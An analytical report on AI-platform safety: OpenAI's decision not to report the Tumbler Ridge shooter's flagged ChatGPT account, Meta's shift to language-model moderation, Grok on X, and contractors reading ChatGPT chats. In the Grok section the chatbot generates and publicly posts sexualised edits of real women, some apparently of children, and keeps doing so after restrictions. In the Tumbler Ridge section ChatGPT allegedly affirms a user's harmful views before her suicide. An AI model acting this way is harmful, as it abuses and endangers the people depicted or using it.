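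O'Leary dated the work with the experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have changed its criteria before the attack. If so, staff could have applied the new criteria to accounts they had recently banned for violence. Nothing in the letter indicates that they did. After the attack, the Canadian government asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Such a review takes much less work than finding new cases, because the company has already identified the accounts and looked at them once.

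### Where the process failed

Detection worked, at least for the first account, and so did the review, in that staff recognised a serious breach and banned the user. The doubts concern the threshold for reporting an account to police, who had the authority to decide, and how the user was able to return after the ban.

CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* quotes Marc Miller, Canada's minister of identity and culture, as saying that OpenAI "made an egregious human error". He would be right if a reviewer had misread messages that plainly met the threshold, and more training might then have prevented the error. But according to O'Leary, the same account would now lead to a different decision, which suggests that the problem was the rule. If staff applied the 2025 threshold correctly and it excluded Van Rootselaar, more careful reviewers would have made the same decision.

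Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the province's complaint, which alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". If this is true, the reviewers had the evidence and enough expertise to recognise the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. They also had no obvious way around the decision, because OpenAI binds its reviewers to confidentiality and an employee who called the Canadian police alone would probably have broken company rules.

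Overruling a reviewer can be reasonable if the second decision-maker adds relevant knowledge. A forensic psychiatrist, for example, could have explained why the messages read like fantasy. An executive's worry about headlines would not have added any such knowledge. Chiang reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) that the plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision, which might show whether it was based on expertise or on worries about publicity.

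A company could also plan for disagreement among reviewers. If trained staff disagree about whether someone is dangerous, that is evidence that the case isn't safe to dismiss. OpenAI could send such cases to an outside clinician with a deadline of, say, one day, and require whoever decides against a referral to write down the reasons. It could do both without having to report everyone whom one reviewer found alarming.

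In a separate failure, OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return missed her second account. According to Tom's Hardware, British Columbia says the company held her name, email and IP addresses, and general location for both accounts. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which a whole family or school may share, so a match on that alone would wrongly link siblings. A match on both IP address and name would be much stronger evidence. How serious this failure was depends on how closely the two accounts' details matched.

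Follman has asked OpenAI whether its software ever flagged the second account, but has had no answer. If it didn't, no reviewer had a second chance to intervene. If it did, a reviewer who didn't know about the ban would have seen a user with no record. Without a link between the accounts, the ban mainly let Van Rootselaar start over, so linking accounts is part of giving reviewers the evidence they need.

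### The effect of hindsight

Anyone reading the chats today knows about the attack that followed, and many of the messages were written after OpenAI made its decision. If Van Rootselaar sent about 30 messages a day from January 2025, she had sent roughly 4,500 by June, less than half of the 10,000 that OpenAI's lawyers count. Her last exchanges, which Follman says were about school shootings, took place on the day of the attack. Reading 4,500 messages at ten seconds each would take more than 12 hours, so the reviewers may well have seen only some of the messages that existed in June.

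The public also sees only one file, which drew attention because the user who wrote it killed eight people, while OpenAI's reviewers saw it among many others. To judge their decision fairly, an outsider would need to read the files that looked similar that summer but whose writers hurt nobody. If 500 users had written similar messages and one of them had attacked someone, the messages alone would have indicated a 0.2% risk. A risk that low might still justify calling the police, but it would make the decision not to call easier to understand.

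OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same problem. O'Leary wrote it sixteen days after the killings, to ministers who had just demanded changes. A better test would be to remove the names from the June 2025 file, mix it with 50 similar files, and give them all to reviewers who had never seen any of them. This test will become harder to run once the chats are public, because reviewers may recognise them.

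If some employees did want to alert the police in June 2025, however, they reached that view without the benefit of hindsight. Their judgment would be the best evidence that the danger was visible at the time, but its strength would depend on how often the same employees recommended referrals. Their warning would be much less impressive if they had made 300 such recommendations that year than if they had made two.

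It is also impossible to say whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months, but they would have had to find grounds to act and keep paying attention after a first visit. In September, OpenAI told the court that the shooting also raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI made this argument as a defendant trying to move the case to British Columbia, but a referral does help only if whoever receives it can act on it.

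### Whether companies should report more users

The plaintiffs' legal argument relies on a duty that applies to psychotherapists, as Field reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026). In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens to harm someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the victims, has asked the federal court to apply a similar duty to OpenAI. The company answers that it should not have to meet the same standard because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

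The therapist comparison fits the staff who reviewed the account better than it fits the chatbot. OpenAI has a point about the differences, since a therapist knows the patient and has years of training. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of the patient during the conversation, while an AI system is "just literally having the conversation". A company that wants to spot dangerous users therefore needs a separate system for judging them. OpenAI had built one by June 2025, and it had flagged this user.

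The moral argument for reporting doesn't depend on the law governing therapists. If a hotel cleaner found a notebook in which a guest described killing people, most of us would want the cleaner to tell someone, even though that law wouldn't apply. It is harder to say how specific the notebook would have to be. The case for reporting would be much clearer if it gave a date and an address than if it contained forty pages of violent fiction.

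Privacy rules did not clearly stop OpenAI from reporting her. British Columbia notes that the company's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States, including the version in force in June 2025, allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to do so. A clear legal duty would remove some of the company's discretion, but the company would at least know when it had done enough. OpenAI may not mind such a duty. In March 2026 David Eby, then the province's premier, said that OpenAI would work with British Columbia to advocate for a national standard for reporting problematic conversations.

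Lowering the reporting threshold would send the police to more people who have done nothing wrong. "Any kind of system like that is going to have false positives," Leyton-Brown told CityNews. He said that automatic reporting of child abuse images has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and that people wrongly put on no-fly lists have struggled to get their names removed.

How many wrongful reports are too many depends on how much harm each one does. If a community would accept 200 wrongful police visits in exchange for one chance to stop a killer, OpenAI should report anyone whose risk of attacking is above about 0.5% (1 in 201). If it would accept only ten, the threshold rises to about 9% (1 in 11). For a novelist, a visit may mean fifteen embarrassing minutes at the door. It may be far worse for someone with paranoid delusions who already believes the police are watching,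 or for a teenager whose parents learn from the officers what she has been writing. Two people can agree on the evidence in a case and still disagree about reporting it because they expect the visit to do different amounts of harm.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that unclear duties and large fines will give AI companies "every incentive" to monitor users more closely and pass more conversations to the police. Lawsuits have a similar effect. A company that fails to report a user who later kills someone may face dozens of claims, while a harmless user who gets a police visit may never learn what prompted it, let alone sue. Even a company that didn't care about safety would then find it cheaper to report too many people. Regulators could correct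 some of this imbalance by making companies publish how many referrals turned out to be groundless.

People may also stop seeking help. For example, a new father might have unwanted thoughts of hurting his baby. The thoughts horrify him and he has no intention of acting on them, but he is ashamed to ask a doctor, so he may ask a chatbot instead. If he believes the company could report him to the police, he may not ask anyone.

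When such a person stays away, the loss depends on how good the chatbot's help is. In Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, Leyton-Brown warns that chatbots tend to affirm whatever users tell them, which can be dangerous for people with delusions. The same article covers a lawsuit by Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT at first directed her daughter to seek help but later reinforced harmful views. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, wants platforms to recognise distress, point the user to help and end the conversation.

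His proposal, which would not involve the police, is worth considering for a case like this one. The judge in the American lawsuits described Van Rootselaar as "an individual who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". It might have been better to contact a crisis team or a parent first, rather than the police. OpenAI did not introduce alerts to parents until the autumn of 2025, after the ban. An option between a ban and a police report would also make the threshold less all-or-nothing.

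Police could easily handle the present number of referrals. OpenAI made about 200 in the third quarter of 2026, and even if a tenth of them had concerned Canada, that would be only 20. If the company lowered its threshold enough to increase referrals a hundredfold, Canadian police would receive about 2,000 a quarter, or 155 a week. If each took two officers four hours, the work would occupy about 31 full-time officers, which the country as a whole could afford.

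Police may lack the skill to assess these referrals more than they lack the time. A small-town detachment might get one in several years, and its officers would have to decide whether a stranger's chat history describes a fantasy or a plan. OpenAI's own staff reportedly disagreed on that question. A specialist unit that advised local police would help. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement, which should make referrals faster but won't make them easier to assess. In the Tarasoff case, the therapist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go about two months before he killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

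### The lawsuits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in an open letter in April 2026, saying he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The same month, victims and relatives filed seven lawsuits in California. Students and staff who were at the school filed another 30 in early September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

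British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. The province and the local school district want the company to pay for the emergency response and for a new school to replace the one that never reopened. They also want the court to order safety changes to ChatGPT. Sharma complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The company had given it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the attack.

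By November the court had 41 suits before it. OpenAI has asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss them all. It denies that it had a duty to warn, and argues that the First Amendment to the US constitution, which guarantees free speech, protects conversations with a chatbot. It also says that ChatGPT is an online service, so the law on defective products doesn't apply. If the court accepted the free-speech argument in full, the plaintiffs could find it much harder to base claims on what ChatGPT told the user. Their complaint that OpenAI didn't report the account to police is different, because it concerns what the company's staff did with what they knew.

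On 3 December Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. The company had cited the RCMP's investigation, an American law on stored communications and privacy law in British Columbia. But no Canadian authority had formally asked the court for secrecy, and the province opposed it, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Corley ordered most of the material released on 8 December but held back passages with practical guidance on explosives and other weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT chats* (2026). The chats should give a clearer picture of what reviewers could have seen in June 2025. OpenAI's internal documents matter more for establishing what the reviewers read and why the company decided as it did, because the chats can't show either.

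Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether the cases belong in British Columbia instead. The province's own suit is now less certain to continue, because voters removed the government that filed it. In November Sharma called on Lorne Doerkson, the incoming Conservative premier, to confirm that he would continue it.

### Canada's response

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 about its policies and its interactions with Van Rootselaar, but the company did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the documents, and OpenAI challenged the order in the province's supreme court in October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and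 whether those answers could influence behaviour, so it may reveal little about the decision not to call the police.

In May, four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports. The finding came from an older case, an investigation begun in 2023 into how the company collected data to train its early models. OpenAI agreed to several changes, including a clearer notice that people may review users' chats.

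The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. It would create a digital safety regulator and place duties on companies that run chatbots. Parliament's summary of the bill includes "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations", and Global News reports that these cover violence as well as suicide and self-harm. The regulator could fine a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, and some offences would carry higher fines.

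The bill leaves many details to later regulations, which could matter more than the bill itself because "intervention" might mean showing a helpline number, ending the chat, or calling the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the province wanted more. The Justice Centre objects to the vagueness for the opposite reason, that a company unsure what the law requires may over-report to be safe.

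A reporting duty would also raise a constitutional question. The Department of Justice Canada's Charter statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A company that volunteers a conversation to the police does so by choice, but if a law compelled it to search for dangerous users and report them, a court might ask whether it was searching on the government's behalf. According to Mondaq's summary, operators would not have to search proactively for harmful content, which would reduce this problem.

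Officials told CNA that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. On that schedule the regulator would begin work around the end of 2028, nearly three years after the attack.

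## Automation in place of moderators at Meta, and image abuse with Grok on X

While OpenAI staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the company decided what to do about it, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing most of its moderation decisions to language models. Meta says they make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. In January 2026, X's own chatbot, Grok, made harmful images and posted them on the platform.

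### Meta's plan of March 2026

Meta has used software to moderate posts for years. According to York and McSherry's history of automated moderation, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2018 that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. People still judged many of the harder posts, and Meta now wants AI to do much of that work too.

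In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* that Accenture is one of the firms that supply moderators, and that the new tools use large language models. Older classifiers learn fixed categories from labelled examples, but a company can give a language model the written rule along with the post, its caption and the comments, which should help it interpret satire and new slang.

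Under Meta's plan, AI takes over repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales. People still write the rules, evaluate the models, make the final decision on appeals against account closures, and handle reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), AI will take the lead only once it has consistently beaten the existing systems "in all of our tests".

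Meta's early published results are impressive but cover a narrow range. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which a review team had caught before. Another cut user reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. A third found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

Software has an advantage in some moderation work. Meta gives the example of someone who logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and then edits the profile. Each event looks harmless to a person reviewing the account, but together they suggest that it was stolen. A joke about a local politician is hard to judge for a different reason. The reviewer may have everything on screen and still not know how people in that town talk.

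Meta also says that the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. These figures don't show how accurate the systems are. A model can process a post in Kiswahili and still misinterpret it, and neither of Meta's two announcements gives an error rate for any single language.

### How fast the people are going

By June, Meta had automated a large part of moderators' work, according to a Financial Times report that several other outlets summarised. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says that language models had taken over half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes the 50% figure to people familiar with the matter and dates the change to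 2026, whereas The Decoder dates it to 2025.

Meta promised a careful rollout and in March described the systems as an experiment. But if the Chinese account is right, it automated half of these requests in under six months. The models may have passed every test in that time, but the Financial Times' sources also said the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year, which gives managers a reason to accept a favourable test result without asking many questions. Meta denies that cost is the motive.

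The cuts came during a wider attempt to run the company with fewer people. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reports for Reuters that executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, according to two people familiar with the plan. Hours before Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May, Zuckerberg backed away from a second round planned for November. By then, internal data suggested that AI agents weren't producing the productivity gains executives had hoped for. Meta told Reuters that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario, and declined to say which units the most drastic ones involved.

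These plans and layoffs were company-wide, so they don't show how many moderators left. Layoff figures would understate the number anyway, because many moderators work for contractors. Meta can cut those jobs by not renewing a contract, without laying off any of its own employees.

Meta employees complained anonymously about the company's moderation in a Guardian article published on 25 November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their description of "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the same article said that some teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. One employee tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

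These employees said the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that should stay up. They also said it had become much harder for users to get a mistake corrected. One said that "even if you know someone at Meta, it's still very difficult to get through" to anyone who can help.

The employees are good witnesses to some of this, such as whether a team they write to still exists. One employee can much less easily tell whether mistakes have become more common across billions of posts, especially if they mostly hear about cases that went wrong. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also judge the replacement harshly.

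Outside counts have similar limits. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, including 514 on Meta's platforms. It had logged 210 on Meta in all of 2025, so the rate rose almost fivefold, though this may simply be because more people had heard of the group. Infobae cautions that these are only the incidents one organisation could document, and that they don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it.

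The employees' worry about speed has better support, some of it from Meta's own data. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A tired moderator's mistakes are limited to one queue, but a software fault can affect every post that passes through the system until somebody notices. Automation therefore increases the need for people who watch for sudden changes, even while it reduces the need for people who read individual posts.

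### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

Meta told the Guardian, as it had told the Financial Times in June, that its automated systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations.

Both figures are relative, so their practical effect depends on how well human reviewers did. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which break the rules. They find 700 of these and wrongly remove 78 harmless posts, so 90% of their removals are correct, the same precision that Social Media Today reports for Meta's enforcement. A model with the advantages Meta claims would find 770 violations and wrongly remove 68 harmless posts. This would be an improvement, though the model would still miss 230 violations.

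Giving both numbers is useful because a platform can also reduce wrongful removals just by removing less. Social Media Today argues that Meta's earlier reduction in mistakes left more harmful posts up. But the reliability of both numbers depends on the test, and Infobae points out that Meta has published no method, definition of a mistake or list of languages for them.

The result could depend on which posts were chosen for the test. If most of them were scams, a model that did very well on scams but badly on satire or threats might still come out ahead on average. The same can happen with languages, as in this invented example.

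| | Share of decisions | Reviewers' mistakes per 1,000 | Model's mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90% | 100 | 80 |
| Other languages | 10% | 100 | 150 |
| All languages | 100% | 100 | 87 |

In this hypothetical table, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as Meta claims, but 50% more for people who write in the less common languages. Meta's average and the insiders' complaint about languages other than English could both be correct. Meta could largely settle the question by publishing the same table with real numbers.

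Someone also has to decide the right answer for each post. Meta says that before deployment it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible standard, but it means that the "humans" in the comparison may be ordinary reviewers, whom Meta also grades against its experts. A model could be more accurate than a contractor with a long queue and still be less accurate than an expert with ten minutes. The test also would not detect mistakes that the experts make, for instance because none of them speaks the dialect of a post.

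The way people label samples can substantially affect Meta's own figures. Its estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which altered how people labelled the samples.

Meta also plans to use AI to estimate how common violating posts are. If similar models remove posts and then count the violations that remain, they may miss the same posts both times. People independently labeling a random sample would catch some of these errors, provided Meta keeps enough skilled reviewers to do this.

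According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, which are useful examples because they include many disputed cases. If Meta's test takes its correct answers from the same pool, however, the models will be tested on cases very similar to those they were trained on. Slang also changes, and a company that relies less on human reviewers will have fewer recent examples for training its models.

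Appeals could distort the count in another way, because a company that counts only restored posts misses the mistakes it never reverses. Suppose software wrongly removes 100 posts, 40 of the owners appeal, and reviewers restore 30. The company would record 30 mistakes. If the appeals process got worse and reviewers restored only ten, it would record ten, even though its software hadn't improved. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates its published precision from samples, which avoids this problem. Meta hasn't said whether the 13% comes from a similar method.

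It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff around June to switch to its own Muse Spark. Accuracy measured on one model doesn't carry over to another, even when both follow the same rules. Yet Meta quoted the same 13% and 10% in June and in November, when it called them the results of its "latest tests". The new model may have scored exactly the same, or Meta may have been repeating the earlier result.

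The number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by 74%. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. It counts that content in hundreds of billions of pieces, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million. The figure is also compatible with a precision of only 90%. If Meta removes 1% of all posts and one removal in ten is wrong, the wrongly removed posts make up 0.1% of all posts.

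### A comparison from outside Meta

In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi and colleagues at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, compared human reviewers with several models from Google, OpenAI and Meta that could process images as well as text. They gave both groups 1,500 videos and scored their judgments on a scale that combines precision with the share of violations found, where 1 is perfect. The people scored 0.98 and the best model 0.91, though the people cost far more.

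This result is the opposite of Meta's but doesn't refute it. The models are now old, and judging whether a brand would want its advertisement beside a video is a different task from judging whether a post is a threat. Zefr also has a commercial interest in how companies moderate. The result is more useful as evidence that reviewers who know a narrow task well can be very accurate. A model's lead over human moderators may therefore partly reflect how a company trains them and how quickly it makes them work.

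Neither comparison tests a third arrangement, in which AI sorts the posts and people decide the uncertain ones. If a model is right on 99% of its high-confidence decisions and 70% of the rest, a company gains little by having people recheck the first group. Having them check the second could help a lot, but only if the model's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy and people get more than 70% of these harder posts right.

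### Who should decide an appeal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants people to keep a much larger role in moderation than Meta plans. In the second of its two essays, EFF recommends that automated systems help moderators rather than replace them, for example by flagging and prioritizing posts. It wants companies to audit their systems for bias, especially for conflict zones and languages with little training data. It also wants users to be able to explain a post's context when they appeal, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly.

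EFF cites internal Meta documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which indicated that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The software was older than today's language models, so the figure doesn't measure how well those models read Arabic. But the case shows that a company can run a very inaccurate system in a major language for some time while outsiders know little about it, which is a good reason to ask for results by language now.

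Some of these deletions do lasting damage. In a 2020 report quoted by EFF, Human Rights Watch wrote that "there is no way of knowing how much" possible evidence of serious crimes has been lost because posts were removed. A witness who films an air strike may lose the account, the phone or their life before anyone hears an appeal. In such cases, alerting a specialist before the software deletes the video is much more useful than correcting the decision three weeks later.

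EFF also grants that automation can spare moderators some of the worst material, and leaves open whether AI will become more accurate. EFF's demand for human review of appeals is therefore compatible with a good deal of automation at the first stage of moderation.

Meta guarantees that a person makes the final decision on appeals about closed accounts, but for single posts it says only that users can still appeal. 凤凰网科技 reports that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals, though this could change. Someone whose post disappears can't easily tell whether a person or software rejected the appeal. Repro Uncensored found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases where users reported appealing, and didn't know whether a person had written any of the replies.

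In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board welcomed the company's March plan because AI might wrongly remove fewer posts, give users better explanations and work better in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and urged Meta to publish how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They consider independent oversight necessary whether people or AI do the moderating.

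A case the Oversight Board decided in June 2026 suggests why it doesn't treat human review as a complete solution. Meta had permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. According to the board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, Meta didn't review these threats swiftly, and escalated them only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. In the first escalated review, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore", but it didn't identify the two threats until a second review.

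So the older mixture of software and people also failed her. A model that recognises a bullseye on a face might have found the posts on the first day, which supports Meta's case for better AI. But when the ordinary process failed, she needed someone inside the company who could escalate her case. Most users don't know anyone at Meta, and the employees who spoke to the Guardian suggest that knowing someone now helps less than it did.

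The board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta closes accounts. In its summary of more than 750 public comments, quoted in Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, many users said that decisions appeared automatic, "with no human oversight, even on appeals". The board asked Meta to give detailed reasons, let users argue their case in writing, and prioritise human review in "edge cases", where the right answer is unclear.

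The board asks for less than EFF, which wants people to decide every appeal. EFF's approach protects users when software fails to flag a difficult case. For example, a model that classifies a news photograph as propaganda with high confidence won't mark it as an edge case. The board would reserve scarce reviewers for the cases where they are most useful, so that a journalist under threat doesn't wait behind thousands of people disputing the removal of a spam link.

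Cost is a weaker objection to EFF's proposal than it may seem. The European Commission counted 165 million appeals under the Digital Services Act across all platforms. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 5.5 million hours, a year's work for about 3,700 people reviewing for 1,500 hours each, and the platforms could share that work. Two minutes is too short for a hard case, but companies could spend less time on most appeals and more on the hard ones. European law already gives users some rights to human involvement in complaints.

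In October 2026, the Oversight Board began to study language models as moderators. The board says it has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It asked the public how such models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders might audit them. The board was still researching these questions, so it had not yet endorsed or rejected Meta's accuracy claims. Its access makes it better able to check those claims than anyone else outside the company, but confidentiality may limit how much evidence it can publish.

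### Grok and the altered photographs

In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or see-through clothes. Grok often made the edit and posted it publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of them were sexualised, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is much less precise than the total because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. A sexualised image also need not show a real person, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims.

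X had far fewer people working on safety than before Musk bought it in 2022. Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported in January 2024 that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30%, and had reduced the number of engineers among them from 279 to 55. Those figures predate the image feature by at least two years, so they are better evidence of a general cutback than of X's staffing that December.

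X limited Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but subscribers could still make the same edits. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok on X from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

Governments acted at about the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. X introduced its two restrictions as government pressure grew, but the timing alone can't prove that the pressure caused them.

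More moderators could not have done much once the images were public. Deleting an image after an hour doesn't remove the copies that people have saved, and users still had the woman's original photograph, so they could have Grok make another image in seconds.

Checking every image before Grok posted it would have been more effective, and affordable. At 15 seconds each, reviewing 4.6 million images in eleven days would take about 12,200 hours a week, or roughly 400 people each reviewing for 30 hours. But if the campaign group's estimate is right, the reviewers would have rejected about 65% of the images, so it would make more sense for the company to stop Grok from making them.

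A change to the feature was also better suited to the harm than human review, because a reviewer usually can't tell from an edited picture whether the person in it agreed. With a rule that Grok must not undress real people, nobody has to make that judgment. The rule also blocks some users who only want to alter pictures of themselves, but many people would find that acceptable.

X needed someone with the authority to make the change more than it needed additional moderators. The evidence was public, and a few people could have understood it within hours. If one of them had been allowed to switch off image editing while engineers worked on a narrower rule, X could have stopped most of the abuse in December. The same person could have spent an afternoon before the launch asking Grok for a few abusive images, and then delayed the launch.

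People also have to check that a restriction works. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the January changes found that it still produced sexualised pictures of people even when told that the subjects had not consented. Testers inside the company could have run the same experiment before X announced the fix and after each update. Reviewers could also have helped the people already affected by finding copies of an image on X, removing them together and reporting pictures of children to the authorities.

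## The workforce that reads chats and harmful content

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations as quality raters, not to look for dangerous users. Cox (2026), in 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described the work from leaked internal documents and real prompts. Most users don't know about these contractors, who work through outside firms, like many of the moderators who check violent videos for Facebook.

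### Project Lily

A rater may see a whole conversation with a "user memories summary" above it. The summary can include what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live, but not their username. According to IBTimes Australia, the rater summarises what the user wanted, then criticises several possible answers and scores each from one to seven.

The raters are supposed to make ChatGPT less flattering, less fond of emojis and less prone to "AI-speak". They also mark it down for claiming personal experiences. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains that ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise check accuracy, so a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together could still score well for its tone.

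OpenAI keeps this work separate from its safety reviews. A rater might still come across a man's plan to hurt his wife without knowing who he is. To do anything about it, the rater would need a way to send the chat to the safety team, and that team would need a way to trace the account.

Before raters see a conversation, OpenAI removes personal details with software called Privacy Filter. OpenAI has released a version that masks names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a corrected version of a standard test, the released filter found 98% of these details. At that rate, and if each miss is independent, it would miss at least one detail in about 18% of conversations that contain ten. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may do better. The company says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and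 performs worse on short texts.

Even a perfect score wouldn't make every chat anonymous. If a woman writes that she is the only vet on a small island and drinks before surgery, anyone who knows the island can identify her, but neither fact falls into the eight categories. Stricter masking would protect her better but leave the rater with less context. Safety reviewers can't use the same filter, because they may need a date and an address to tell a plan from a fantasy.

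OpenAI includes chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans in its training data unless the user switches off a setting, and it excludes business accounts by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out applies only to new conversations, and users can also keep a conversation out of training by choosing a temporary chat.

OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users that people might read their chats. After publication, it pointed to a help page where it says that staff and outside service providers may read content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or "improve model performance", and that it logs all such access. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few people would look. Some users in the leaked chats had asked ChatGPT to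 keep the conversation secret.

European law may require more than that. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. OpenAI therefore couldn't avoid this duty by hiding usernames from contractors. The ruling leaves open whether a help page is enough to meet it.

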